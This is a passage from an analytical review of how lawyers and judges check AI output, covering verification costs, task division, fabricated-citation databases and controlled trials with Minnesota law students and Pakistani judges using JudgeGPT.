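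These practitioners wanted help with particular steps. Two wanted AI to propose search terms but preferred to run the search themselves. Another thought summaries would speed up her reading, and a colleague said she would use a summary at first but probably wouldn't rely on it once she reached the specific issue. Guan and colleagues contrast this step-by-step help with "end-to-end" tools, which let the user control only the input and output. Their prototype offers help at each step and leaves the legal inferences to the user, but they had not tested it. Five participants are enough to discover a need but far too few to show how common it is. Precedents play a supporting role in Chinese law, so lawyers in England or the United States may need more help with reasoning from them.

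*Legally-Informed Explainable AI* (Mansi, Karusala and Riedl, 2025) is a position paper with no participants, so it has no data on lawyers' needs, and its main example is medical. Mansi and colleagues argue that an explanation should be actionable, meaning that the user can act on it, and contestable, meaning that people can use it to challenge the system. They also distinguish information about the law from information that could later serve as evidence. For example, a doctor might need to know that they are fully liable for a decision made with the hospital's own AI system, and a patient's lawyer could use the doctor's notes on that decision in a malpractice claim. Likewise, a record of what a legal tool showed on screen could help either side if the client sues.

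In a later study, *Drawing Out Legal Risks*, the same research group (Mansi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) did work with lawyers. They gave eight US lawyers written scenarios about medical AI, asked each for a legal memo, and then interviewed each for 15 minutes. In one scenario, a translation tool failed to remove patients' private details before sending text to an outside company. When the researchers asked which missing facts might determine the outcome, the lawyers answered with branching questions. For example, if the hospital required the doctor to use the tool, the doctor would legally be expected to do less checking than if the doctor had chosen it. This is good evidence that lawyers look for the point that decides an answer and think about how the answer would change if a fact did.

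None of this establishes that lawyers decide better when they get what they ask for. Chen and colleagues tested JudgmentLens with 16 readers who had no legal training. The readers finished faster than with an ordinary PDF, reported less effort and felt they understood the decision better, but their comprehension scores did not reliably differ. Professionals may also ignore what designers give them. Simkute (2024), in *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts*, reviewed research on experts in several fields and reported that they often find explanations frustrating and do not engage with them.

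### Who pays for the extra reading

More information takes longer to read, and clients may refuse to pay for the time. According to Law Journal Newsletters (2026), people keep asking when generative AI will take 20% off their legal bills. Yuvaraj (2025) casts doubt on that saving in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, arguing that each gain in efficiency from AI brings a correspondingly greater need to verify the output by hand, so the net value may be negligible for much core legal work. On this view, a screen with six kinds of information adds to the checking that already cancels the benefit.

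The best reply is that the lawyer has to check the work whichever screen they see, so the fair comparison is between checking with the information and checking without it. In the lease example, the solicitor with the checkpoint tool could have found the problem by reading the whole lease against the email, whereas the display would have sent her straight to clause 22. Some evidence from outside law suggests that better information need not slow people down. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) describes an earlier trial in which people who received evidence for and against each option made better decisions than people who received recommendations, and took no longer.

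Developers can also match the display to the stakes. Simkute proposes adjusting explanations to the user's expertise, the level of risk and the time available. A covering letter may need only a link to the file, while a notice ending a lease should come with all six items. Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a practitioner's response to Yuvaraj, argues that lawyers adopt AI for the gains on parts of a file and can leave it out of the rest. It also objects that the paradox rests on no new empirical evidence. If checking would still take more work than the tool saves, Williams's options include using the tool only on the parts that the lawyer can verify, or not at all.

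This answers the objection for a task like the lease, where one clause decides the matter. It is less convincing for a research memo, because a list of contrary authorities spares the lawyer the search but not the hours of reading. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) also warns that weighing evidence on both sides takes more mental effort and that decision-makers may prefer a simple recommendation. A lawyer on a fixed fee who already has a draft letter on the screen has an obvious reason to skip weighing the evidence.

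### When the argument is also a sales pitch

Companies that sell legal AI also use the design argument to market their products. Luminance, which sells AI for contract work, makes much the same case on its web page *Human-in-the-Loop Won’t Save You*. It argues that lawyers verify AI output at the end of long workflows and against hard deadlines, so telling them to verify more carefully will not make the output accurate. It offers its own product as the answer, with several models running in parallel, a "Panel of Judges" to choose between their interpretations, and an automatic verifier, but gives no test results. If any vendor can call its product transparent or human-centred, a buyer learns little from those words.

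An argument can be right even if a company profits from it, and the buyer can test this one. Each of the six items describes something that is either on the screen or missing. A firm can give the tool a lease and an emailed notice, check whether the assumed facts appear, then change one and see whether the answer changes. "Human in the loop" is harder to test, since a single "approve" button satisfies it.

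The test also shows a difference between Luminance's pitch and human-centred design. Much of the page is about making the answer more accurate before the lawyer sees it. That is useful, but a more accurate letter with an "approve" button is still a checkpoint, and the solicitor still would not know that nobody had looked at the companies register. Luminance also promises reasoning and traceable citations, which a buyer should test on an old matter whose outcome the firm already knows, because a tool can fill in all six items and get several of them wrong.

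## The case for dividing tasks between people and machines

Supporters of compulsory approval and of human-centred design assume that a person and a machine working on the same task combine their strengths. Supporters of separation, who write mostly about judges, reject this and would give each task entirely either to a person or to a machine.

Supporters of dividing tasks between people and machines are arguing against official policy in many courts. In Germany, where courts are testing AI tools, the justice ministry insists that a human must always make the final decision in a dispute and answer for it personally, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence in court*. Supporters of separation think this arrangement can hide a loss of control. *Artificial Intelligence in Court* (2018), which predates the current language models, argued that judges would keep their decision-making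 power if they worked separately from the machine, but could lose it without noticing if they worked with it.

### Why shared work can be worse than open delegation

Engineers have long planned automation by listing what people do better and what machines do better. They call these lists MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". A court's list might say that software reads fast but misses context, and that judges understand context but tire. Supporters of dividing tasks argue that even if the list is right, the court can't count on getting both speed and understanding by having a judge check the software, because checking a machine is a different job from judging and people are bad at it.

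People tend to assume that a machine thinks as they do. A good clerk who has handled a difficult point of law will rarely get an easy date wrong, so a judge may trust software in the same way without evidence that the trust is warranted. People also find errors hardest to spot in work they do poorly themselves, which is where they most want help.

Vigilance, which psychologists define as the ability to notice rare, unpredictable events over a period of time, also declines, and it declines faster the more capable the automation seems. The decline is most pronounced when the machine handles only some of the tasks and the person has to do the others while monitoring it, as a judge with an AI assistant and a full list of hearings must. Skills also decline when people stop using them, though the evidence comes mostly from flying, driving and medical diagnosis, and supporters of dividing tasks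 extend it to judges by analogy.

The argument so far shows only that human review is weak. Supporters add that it can be worse than openly delegating decisions to software, because the promise of review makes courts less careful about the tools they adopt. A court that openly handed a decision to software would need a law permitting it and good evidence that the software worked. If a judge is going to check the output, the court may accept weaker legal authority and weaker evidence.

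In a hypothetical example, a court would fully delegate a task only to a tool that is wrong in at most 2% of cases, but accepts one that is wrong in 10% because a clerk will check it. If the clerk catches half the errors, 5% of cases still come out wrong, more than twice the rate the court would accept under full delegation. The clerk would have to catch four in five errors to bring the rate down to 2%.

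The argument has limits, because the harm in this example comes from the looser standard. A court that insisted on the 2% tool and then had the clerk check its output would do better still, unless the clerk changed right answers to wrong ones. The argument is therefore a good reason to test every tool as if nobody would check its output, but a much weaker reason to remove the clerk.

*Towards a New Grammar of Reasoning for Artificial Legal Intelligence* (2026) finds no judicial system in which AI replaces human judges. Estonia officially denied news reports that it was developing a "robot judge" for small claims. Evidence on people and AI working together is easier to find, and some of it is favourable. In several experiments, lawyers did better work with AI than without it.

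### From "AI reasons differently" to "AI cannot assist"

Supporters of separation also argue that AI reasons differently from a judge. A judge, at least in continental European systems, starts from a general rule and applies it to the case. A language model, on this account, starts from patterns in many past texts and applies them to the new case without following any legal method. It may therefore reach the same result as the judge in a way that does not justify that result. *Artificial Intelligence in Court* mentions a week-long contest in October 2017 in which a program called CaseCruncher Alpha got 86.6% of its predictions right, while commercial lawyers got 62.3%. A program can predict decisions accurately, however, without having reasons for them.

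Some scholars argue that human judges are black boxes too, so courts should compare human and machine outputs and ignore how each was reached. Others reply that judges must give reasons, so they cannot properly issue a result that no acceptable legal reasons support.

That is a fair argument against treating a model's text as a judgment, but it doesn't rule out using the model for assistance. A sniffer dog finds drugs by a process that no customs officer shares or could describe. Officers use dogs anyway, because they can measure how often a dog is right and open the suitcase to check. A difference in method can even be useful, since two checkers who make different kinds of mistake will together catch more errors than two who make the same kind.

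Supporters of separation concede that the difference in reasoning, taken alone, looks like a reason to have a judge check the machine. They base their claim of harm on evidence that people monitor machines badly, so their argument depends much more on human psychology than on the nature of AI.

Some of its claims about AI's abilities are also out of date. Supporters discuss no model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, both from early 2025, and quote a 2023 essay in which Noam Chomsky and two colleagues denied that such systems can distinguish the possible from the impossible. They also say that AI fails to derive a general rule from individual cases and apply it to a new one. Current models can do both, though not always correctly. A legal tool often doesn't need to derive the rule. The Default Assistant in Los Angeles starts with the statutory requirements and applies them one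 by one to the file, the top-down order supporters associate with judges. Their point that models lack consciousness and bodily experience isn't out of date, but it has no obvious bearing on whether a list of payment dates is right.

### From case management to draft judgments

To decide which tasks to separate, supporters rank the uses of AI in court by how much each can affect the decision. The ranking runs from least to most:

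- **Work before and after the decision.** Software receives and sorts filings, a chatbot answers the public's questions, and another program removes names from a finished judgment before publication.
- **Organising the case.** Software extracts data from documents, filters them by a criterion the judge has set, or turns speech in the courtroom into text.
- **Summarising.** The tool condenses evidence, expert reports or case law.
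- **Detecting features.** The tool looks for things the judge might miss, such as similar past cases or, more ambitiously, facial signs that a witness is lying.
- **Answering questions about the case.** The judge asks whether, on certain assumptions, a manufacturer is liable for the harm its product did.
- **Drafting.** The tool writes one or more complete judgments and may recommend the one least likely to lose on appeal.

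Supporters would give machines much of the first two kinds of work, because it doesn't need a judge's skills, once someone has confirmed that the tool can do the specific task. Further down the list, where the contributions of judge and machine become hard to separate, they want people to choose openly between the two, even if that means banning AI from parts of a judge's work. They say people who dislike the result should argue for changing what a judge is, rather than let software change it without any announcement.

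The ranking is useful, but separable and shared work are harder to tell apart than they seem. Supporters recommend speech-to-text partly because everyone in the courtroom can read and correct the transcript as it appears, which is human review of a machine's output. A chatbot for the public has little influence on the judge, but if it gives a tenant the wrong deadline, the judge may never hear the case. Removing names from a finished judgment is much more clearly separable, because the software can no longer affect the decision, though a missed name can still harm someone.

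### When a summary selects the evidence

Summarising is the hardest task to place when dividing work between people and machines. A generative model's summary may state a fact that the original does not contain, and what it leaves out can matter just as much. Supporters of the division accept that summarising can affect the substance of a decision, but they rate the effect as fairly low because they assume a summary only selects from existing information.

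In a hypothetical dispute over cracks in a house, an expert's 60-page report concludes that a neighbour's building work probably caused them. On page 14 the expert mentions that he could not get into the cellar. The AI summary gives his conclusion but leaves out the cellar. The judge then weighs the evidence alone, as the division of labour requires, and never asks about the cellar, though that question might have undermined the expert's opinion. Choosing which facts deserve attention is part of deciding, so the machine made part of the decision even though it was only assigned the summary.

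The court could ban AI summaries of evidence and have the judge read all 60 pages. It could have the judge check the summary against the report, which brings back the checkpoint and saves little time. Or it could show the summary to both sides, as the American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator does with its summaries of the parties' claims. The last option seems best, because the neighbour's lawyer has a strong motive to notice the missing cellar, but it is still shared work, with the checking moved from the judge to the parties.

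### Making the institution prove that oversight works

Green (2021), a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School of Public Policy, wants institutions to decide when people and algorithms may share a task. He argues that governments' reliance on individual human overseers lets agencies and software vendors avoid accountability for the harm that algorithms cause. Under his proposal, an agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm should be part of the decision, and give empirical evidence that its planned human oversight would work. The justification would then go to democratic public review, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after approval.

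Suppose a court wants software to recommend outcomes in debt cases, with clerks checking each one. An ordinary approval rule would let the court start once it had stated in writing that a clerk would review every recommendation. Green's proposal would require a trial first. The court might plant 100 errors in realistic files and count how many the clerks caught. If they caught 45, the court would have to publish that figure and then defend it, improve the arrangement or give up the tool.

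The trial would also have to copy real working conditions. Green told the Financial Times that human oversight of algorithms such as Gmail's spam protection sometimes fails because the overseers have many cases and little time (summarised in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025). Clerks who catch 45 errors in a quiet week may catch far fewer at the end of a long list.

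In *Judges-in-the-loop?*, a study of the EU's AI Act, Banks (2026) finds that overseeing high-risk decision support is too big a task for individual judges alone, which gives this approach some support. Green's proposal also partly resembles separation. He assigns decisions to people or algorithms based on how much discretion each decision needs and how far the algorithm can be trusted.

Supporters of separation like the proposal but doubt that it would stop an agency determined to use a tool, because the agency could invent a justification. The court in the example could plant only obvious errors, or tell the clerks that they were being tested, and then report an excellent catch rate. Publication only partly fixes this weakness, because outsiders can criticise a bad trial only if the court discloses how it ran the trial. Having an independent body choose the errors would help more. But an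 open choice between human and machine can be abused in the same way, since a court can call a task "organisational" and hand it to a machine without any trial.

Public approval can also conflict with judicial independence. In an interview published by Plattform Lernende Systeme, a German network of AI experts, the interviewee favours a state-developed system for the courts but warns that the executive usually controls the money. The interviewee also says that AI support must never become a duty to use it or to adopt its proposals. A judge who prefers to work without a tool could come under pressure to use it once it has passed public review at public expense.

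### Doing without generative tools

In *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?*, Gultekin-Várkonyi (2026) suggests that lawyers and courts should not use generative tools at all until fabrication and overreliance are completely solved, and she considers a complete solution impossible. She discusses tools for research, drafting and litigation analytics, as well as chatbots for the public.

She argues that the two problems make each other worse. Fabrications appear in confident, human-sounding prose, which discourages readers from checking. A judge who relies on an invented fact cannot give a credible explanation of the decision, so the duties of explanation and oversight in European law become formalities. Careful checking would help, but she shares Yuvaraj's worry that it can take more effort than the tool saves.

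Her examples show that the danger is real, but not how common it is. In July 2025 a federal judge in New Jersey withdrew an opinion containing made-up quotations and misdescribed rulings, after lawyers questioned its accuracy. In Turkey, an enforcement office preferred a chatbot's rent calculation to undisputed documents, though her source for this is a LinkedIn post.

Her condition is also very strict. Even trainees would fail it, since they all make mistakes and partners rely too much on the good ones. Elsewhere in the article, Gultekin-Várkonyi states her conclusion more narrowly, objecting to the routine use of generative tools in legally consequential decisions. That version is much easier to defend because it allows a tool that suggests search terms or tidies a covering letter. She also discusses tools that are "explainable by design", whose explanations follow the structure of legal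 argument so that an opponent can contest them. Supporters of human-centred design want something similar.

Refusing a tool that would help also harms people, but they are harder to identify than the victims of a fabricated citation. The research attorneys in Los Angeles have roughly four seconds for each page of a debt file, and taking away their AI assistant would not give them more time to read. If they miss that a debt is too old to enforce, the defendant may have to pay it. German courts face rising caseloads and a coming wave of retirements, according to Plattform Lernende Systeme, and the delays hurt people with cases before them. These pressures don't prove that any particular tool helps, and a bad one could make an overworked court worse.

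Abstaining from generative tools need not mean going back to paper, because keyword search and other software that only finds and displays existing text cannot invent a case. Turbék, an independent expert on AI regulation, recommends a less drastic course than abstaining. He wants every court to adopt a formal AI policy before it uses any tool, then begin with lower-risk administrative functions. He also wants the reasons for each decision to be the judge's own intellectual work. Courts could then learn from mistakes in small matters before they bring software closer to the judgment, provided they assess risk by how an error would affect the people involved. Software that formats finished judgments should therefore be introduced well before a chatbot that tells tenants when to file, although both count as administration.

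## Whether lawyers catch errors, and when in the work AI helps

Supporters of compulsory approval assume that a lawyer who reads a finished draft will find most of its mistakes. Supporters of separation doubt this, and supporters of human-centred design think the lawyer needs help earlier, while the decision is still open. The evidence comes from court records of AI errors that got through and from four experiments with law students and judges. The experiments are better evidence, although the court records get more publicity.

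### Fabricated citations in court

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material, mostly fabricated citations. It held 2,334 cases by late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Eleven months earlier it held about 712, and courts wrote nine in ten of those decisions during 2025 (Bloomberg Government, 2025, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*). Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) counts 100 suspected and confirmed cases in the UK.

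The flow of new cases now seems to be slowing. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the part of the fourth that had passed. He credits the fall mostly to better models and tools, and says he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered. But part of the fall may reflect delay in finding cases. If the quarterly figures cover the whole database, about 940 of its cases date from before 2026, some 230 more than it held at the end of 2025. Charlotin evidently keeps finding old cases, so the counts for recent quarters will probably grow too.

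Most of the people in the database are not lawyers. Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the list on 12 October and counted 1,492 American entries, of which 885 concerned people representing themselves and 587 involved a lawyer. The number involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to that date. Courts usually don't establish which tool the lawyer used. Of the 117 lawyers' entries that name one, about half name ChatGPT or another GPT model, but 30 to 40 name a product sold to lawyers. *Handling Hallucinations* (UNC Law Library, 2026) points out that those products hallucinate too, so a firm cannot solve the problem by banning chatbots.

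Pfefferkorn observes in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that filings with AI errors continue despite court orders on AI, ethics opinions and training courses. Large institutions can make the same mistake. In November 2026 the Guardian, quoted in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026), reported that a senior prosecutor for the Crown Prosecution Service had cited a non-existent case to the High Court in London. The Guardian understood that the reference came from an AI answer to an internet search. Two senior judges called the prosecutor's explanation of how it got into the argument "unsatisfactory".

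The Delaware case *Leiske v. Kidd*, described in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026), is more useful because it involves a second look at a brief already known to be faulty. The defendants complained that the plaintiffs' brief contained made-up quotations and legal rules. A day later, the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted having revised it with generative AI without checking the citations, and submitted a new version. The new version dropped the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. Checking whether a case supports a claim requires reading the case, which takes longer than the minute a lawyer needs to check whether a quotation is genuine.

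Judges have also signed such material, as in the withdrawn New Jersey opinion of July 2025. In *Payne v. State*, decided in May 2026, the Georgia Supreme Court vacated a trial court's order in a matter involving two fabricated cases and two misdescribed ones. Charlotin lists both the prosecutor and the judge as users of AI in that case. Both had a duty to check what they signed. About two weeks before *Payne*, a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award that relied on four invented cases and an invented scholarly work.

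### What the cases cannot show

None of this measures how often review fails. The failure rate is the number of errors that got past reviewers divided by the number they had a chance to catch, and nobody knows the second number. An invented case leaves no public trace if a lawyer deletes it before filing or if the opponent never looks it up. Nobody knows how many filings involve AI either, so 2,334 cases could come from a common failure or a very rare one.

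The database is also a poor sample for judging how well lawyers review AI output. Many of its entries concern people who did not check anything, as the Delaware lawyer admitted, and self-represented litigants outnumber lawyers by three to two in the American entries. These cases are evidence that people skip review, but they provide little evidence about whether someone who does review the output, with time to read it, would catch the error.

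An invented case is the AI mistake most likely to reach the list because it is the easiest to prove. The other side only has to search for it. The omissions that worry Williams, such as a binding decision the tool never mentioned, give the other side nothing to search for. A falling count of invented cases is good news, but lawyers could still be filing AI work that misreads a real case or leaves one out as often as before.

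### Forty citations

Even a low error rate per citation can leave a reviewer with a brief that probably contains a mistake. Suppose an AI tool drafts a brief with 40 citations, and each has an independent 2% chance of being wrong. The chance that all 40 are right is 0.98^40, or about 45%, so the brief has about a 55% chance of containing at least one error.

Suppose a lawyer then reviews the brief and catches 80% of the errors. Each citation now has a 0.4% chance of being wrong and uncorrected, so the chance that at least one error survives is 1 − 0.996^40, or about 15%. That is a large improvement, but roughly one brief in seven would still go to court with a bad citation after a review that most people would call good. The lawyer would have to catch about 94% of the errors to reduce the figure to 5%, and nearly 99% to reduce it to 1%.

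These figures assume independence, meaning that one wrong citation doesn't make the next more likely to be wrong, and missing one error doesn't make the lawyer more likely to miss another. Neither assumption is very realistic. If both held, about one brief in 850 would contain five or more errors. Yet two decisions from late April 2026 in Charlotin's database concern lawyers who had cited seven and five invented cases respectively. Courts are more likely to write about a brief with many fakes, which explains some of the difference, but errors probably do cluster, because a model that misunderstands a question is likely to get several authorities wrong together.

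Missed errors also cluster by reviewer. Suppose four lawyers in five check every citation perfectly and the fifth checks none. The profession still catches 80% of errors on average, but 11% of briefs go out with a mistake, instead of the 15% that would if every lawyer missed one error in five. Better tools or methods of checking are needed if every lawyer misses some errors, but if a minority do no checking, firms need to find them, and a requirement to sign or a penalty for not looking might work. The court records look more like a minority not checking, although courts are also more likely to notice a brief that nobody checked.

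Better models may reduce the number of errors that survive a lawyer's review by less than one would expect. People get worse at noticing errors as errors become rarer and the machine seems more capable, and supporters of separation rely on this decline in vigilance for their argument. Suppose a new model cuts the error rate from 2% of citations to 0.5%, and the lawyer, who now goes weeks without finding an error, relaxes and catches 20% of errors instead of 80%. Errors would survive in 0.4% of citations, the same as before. A fall that steep is an invented worst case, and no published trial has measured how far lawyers' attention drops as their tools improve.

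Finished drafts also cause anchoring, in which people who start from someone else's figure or wording tend to stay close to it. The solicitor in the lease example, who corrected only a comma, considered only the question the letter addressed. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, a commentary by a consultant who trains lawyers, warns that even an author who edits an AI summary of their own report may emphasise different parts than they would have alone. The warning is plausible, but it is based on practice and not on measurement. Anchoring can also help, since a person who starts from a good draft may do better than one who starts from nothing.

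### The Minnesota trial: AI at the start

Many lawyers would expect AI help early in their work to do damage, because a lawyer who has a machine read the cases will not understand them and will be unable to answer a judge's questions. Four law professors at the University of Minnesota expected this too, and registered the prediction before starting the study they report in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning* (Bednar, Cleveland and colleagues, 2026). They randomly divided about 100 second- and third-year law students into two groups and gave both the same four tasks.

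The students played junior associates at a law firm. Their tasks concerned servitudes on personal property, restrictions that stay attached to a thing when someone else buys it. Few of the students would have known the subject. The tasks were as follows.

1. **Synthesis.** A partner asked for a short memo setting out the legal rule, based on five supplied sources. The packet was 12 pages long and the students had up to 75 minutes. One group used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other worked by hand.
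2. **Comprehension.** Both groups answered six multiple-choice questions in ten minutes, without AI and without the packet.
3. **Application.** Both groups had 60 minutes to apply the rule to a new set of facts, recommend arguments and answer the other side's. Nobody had AI, but the students could look at their own memo from the first task.
4. **Revision.** Everyone had 20 minutes to improve the second memo with Gemini.

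Daniel Schwarcz, one of the professors, explains in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* that the students in the AI group had instructions to upload the sources and ask the model for the rule, then read the sources themselves, check the answer against them and ask follow-up questions. In Chiodo and colleagues' terms, this was an involved interaction, in which the person takes part during the process.

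Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* reports that AI improved the synthesis memos by 50% to 70%, and that students using it finished in about 61 minutes, compared with 70 for the others. The students who had used AI for the first task did no worse than the others on the comprehension test, and they wrote better memos on the third task, when nobody had AI. Among students whose first memos were equally good, early use of AI made no further difference to the third task. Schwarcz concludes that AI helped the students understand the rule and that they retained that understanding.

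Better understanding is the natural explanation for the AI group's gain on the third task, but better notes could also explain it. The students no longer had AI but kept their first memos, and those the AI group had written with its help were much better. Either explanation fits the fact that the gain disappears when first memos of equal quality are compared. Of the four tasks, only the closed-book test could distinguish between these explanations, and the reported result there is that early AI use did no harm. The trial is therefore good evidence that early AI use doesn't leave a lawyer helpless an hour later, but weaker evidence that it improves the lawyer's own grasp of the law.

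A reader commenting on Leiter Reports' *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?* (2026) raised a different objection, suggesting that the group without AI had too little time to absorb the packet, so the trial compared AI-assisted review with a cursory human reading. One of the professors replied that the packet ran to fewer than 5,000 words and that the team had tested the time limit in advance. Students without AI used about 70 of their 75 minutes and had a financial reason to do well. He conceded that some students would have done better with more time, and that nobody knows how they split their time between reading and writing. This concession doesn't weaken the trial's findings much, because lawyers also work to deadlines.

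He was firmer that the researchers had made the exercise artificial by breaking the work into pieces. A real partner asks for a memo on a topic and doesn't supply the sources, tell the associate to find the rule before applying it, or explain how to use the software. This structure may partly explain the result, since a student who has to settle what the rule is before thinking about the client will probably notice more than one who asks a chatbot to do the whole job at once. That is somewhat encouraging for supporters of human-centred design because a well-designed tool could impose the same structure, though any benefit would be due to the structure as much as to the AI.

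### The Minnesota trial: AI at the end

The fourth task went less well. Students with weak memos generally improved them with AI, but students with strong memos often made them worse. The professors write that the result in many cases was "a modest deterioration". They had expected AI to help everyone, even if not equally.

Here a student wrote the text, and it got worse after a machine proposed improvements. At a law firm's checkpoint, a person looks for mistakes in something a machine has written, so this result isn't quite evidence that people are bad at reviewing AI output. It bears more on the lawyer who asks for a final polish, as the Delaware lawyer did, than on the partner who signs off.

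There is some overlap, because the students had to decide which changes to keep. Schwarcz suspects they deferred too much, because they had only 20 minutes left at the end of three hours of hard work, and AI can change a word in a way that makes the meaning less clear without looking wrong. He also thinks writers are badly placed to spot new ambiguity in their own text, because they already know what they meant. He presents this as speculation, and the trial contains no comparison that would test it.

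Inconsistent grading may explain part of the pattern. Some of the memos that scored highest before revision were graded generously by chance, and such memos tend to score lower the next time even if nobody changes them. Low-scoring memos tend to score higher the next time for the same reason. Everyone in this task used Gemini, so there was no group revising by hand to show how much of the levelling came from AI. The finding is a reason for care, but it doesn't prove that polishing with AI harms good work.

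The professors' advice follows the results fairly closely. According to Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*, Schwarcz recommends using AI on narrow, well-defined parts of a project, only where the lawyer can assess its reasoning, and sparingly when tired or pressed for time. The advice about tiredness and time pressure is awkward for anyone who relies on a final sign-off as a checkpoint, because sign-off usually comes when the deadline is closest and the lawyer is most tired.

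### Earlier trials and better models

Two older trials show how quickly results of this kind go out of date. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) tested GPT-4, the leading OpenAI model of 2023. The Hindu reports that 60 Minnesota law students each completed four assignments (a complaint, a contract, a section of an employee handbook and a client memo), using GPT-4 for two. They worked much faster with the model, spending 32% less time on the complaint, but quality improved by a statistically reliable amount only on the contract. The model helped students with low scores on a baseline test and hurt some of those with high scores.

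Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with newer tools in *AI-Powered Lawyering*. They had 127 students complete six legal tasks with Vincent AI (a legal research product that uses retrieval), with o1-preview (an OpenAI model that reasons in steps before answering), or with no AI. The students still worked faster with AI, and this time the quality of their work also improved, most of all on complex tasks such as drafting a persuasive letter or analysing a complaint. Both strong and weak students benefited. The o1-preview model deepened the students' legal analysis, while Vincent AI did not increase the number of hallucinations in their work. The researchers suggest combining retrieval with step-by-step reasoning.

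The result on hallucinations is as close as any of these trials comes to measuring review. The researchers examined finished work, so an invented case counted only if the model had produced it and the student had left it in. Students using Vincent AI did no worse on this measure than students working without AI. The result doesn't show whether the tool invented few cases or the students caught the ones it invented, and a law firm would need to know which before deciding how much checking to pay for.

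Over three models, AI went from making students faster to making them better. The Minnesota trial used a 2025 model that Google has since replaced more than once, so a student with a current model would probably get a better first memo. It is harder to guess whether the student would check that memo as carefully.

All three trials used students, whom Schwarcz considers fair stand-ins for lawyers in their first year or two. He expects senior lawyers to get more out of AI, because they have spent their careers judging whether other people's work is good enough. He may be right, but senior lawyers are also the most likely to be reviewing long documents late at night, between other matters. He would like to test this but has not found the money, since the experiment would need about 100 practising lawyers for three hours each. A trial that lasts an afternoon also cannot show what years of AI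 use do to a lawyer's skills. Schwarcz still regards that long-term effect as the biggest risk, and he bans AI in his own first-year classes.

### JudgeGPT in Pakistan

The largest trial took place in working courts. For *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) built an assistant called JudgeGPT with Pakistan's judiciary and randomly divided 1,559 trial judges into three groups. One group of 1,197 received the tool and a course on using it for judicial work. A second group of 180 received the tool and a general course on law and technology. The remaining 182 received only the general course.

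JudgeGPT is a RAG tool that runs on GPT-4-family models. It searches about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes, and its answers have footnotes that open the passages it used. The targeted course had six evening lectures over three weeks, with practical assignments. It taught judges to check answers against the sources and warned them that open-ended legal questions are especially likely to produce hallucinations.

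Judges who took the targeted course sent about 212 prompts each, while those who had the same tool but took the general course sent about 25. The targeted course also led judges to use the tool more for improving their own text and summarising, and less for open-ended legal questions. It had recommended the first two uses as valuable and low-risk. A short course apparently moved experienced professionals towards uses that are easier to check, without any change to the software. This is some evidence against the view that good use depends mainly on the interface, although both groups had footnotes they could open.

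In a district where about a fifth of the judges had received the tool and the targeted course, the courts resolved an estimated 1,848 more cases a year, a rise of 6.3% on the average. Appeals did not increase, and if anything fell very slightly. Judges did not report longer hours. The researchers also had a language model compare judgments each judge wrote before and after the course. It rated the later one better about 59% of the time for judges with the tool and targeted training, against 42% for those without the tool. Two Pakistani lawyers who made similar comparisons agreed with the model about as often as they agreed with each other.

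In nearly 60% of prompts, judges asked JudgeGPT for information, such as an explanation of a procedure. In about a fifth, the judge had already settled the outcome and wanted help writing it up. In another fifth, the judge asked the tool to assess the right decision, supply the reasoning, or write an order with little input from the judge. Mehmood and colleagues conclude that judges did not use JudgeGPT as an autonomous decision-maker. That is fair for most prompts, but a fifth is a large share for work that nearly everyone in the debate says judges should do themselves. At the trained judges' average rate of use, it comes to roughly one such request per judge per week. The logs don't record what the judge did with the answer, so some of these requests may have been a way of testing a view the judge had already formed.

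#### How far the district figures go

The 6.3% figure deserves more caution than the numbers on use. Pakistan publishes case totals by district, not by judge, so the researchers could not compare the cases of judges with and without the tool. Instead, they compared districts by the share of judges who had taken the first targeted course in spring 2024. Participating judges were randomly assigned to the early course, but they had chosen to join the programme, so districts with many early trainees may also have had many keen judges. Mehmood and colleagues respond that districts with high and low exposure looked similar beforehand and that their case numbers had not been diverging in earlier years. These checks help, but they might not detect differences in keenness.

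The court data end in December 2024, and the two comparison groups took the general course in early 2025, so those judges had not taken any course when the extra cases appeared. The district result therefore reflects both the tool and three weeks of professional training, and nobody can say how much each contributed.

The size of the effect is also hard to account for. If the trained fifth of a district's judges produced the whole 6.3% increase, each of them must have resolved about 30% more cases. The average judge in the study decides 115 cases a month, so that would be more than 300 additional cases each over 40 weeks. In that time, the trained judges sent JudgeGPT a little over 200 prompts each. More than one extra case per prompt seems a lot for a tool used mainly to explain law and tidy prose. Some of the increase may have come from a second group of judges who were trained that autumn,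 from judges reusing good templates, or from greater use of generative AI in general, which those who took the targeted course reported. The true effect may also be smaller than the estimate. More than one year of data after the training would help to settle this.

Appeals are a weak test of quality as well. The ones counted here go to another judge within the same trial courts, and review by the higher courts takes years. A losing party also has to notice the mistake and be able to afford an appeal. The trial did not check whether the judges' footnotes supported the text they were attached to, or how many of the tool's errors the judges caught. It provides good evidence that training changes how judges use AI, moderate evidence that the package helped courts get through more cases, and almost no evidence about how well judges review the tool's output.

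### What the trials say about timing

The trials do not show that AI helps at the start of legal work and harms at the end. In Minnesota, both groups had AI at the end and only one also had it at the start, so the trial shows that early help was worth adding but does not compare early help with late help. In Pakistan, the trained judges moved towards using AI for editing with no visible loss of quality, although the same use had hurt strong memos in Minnesota.

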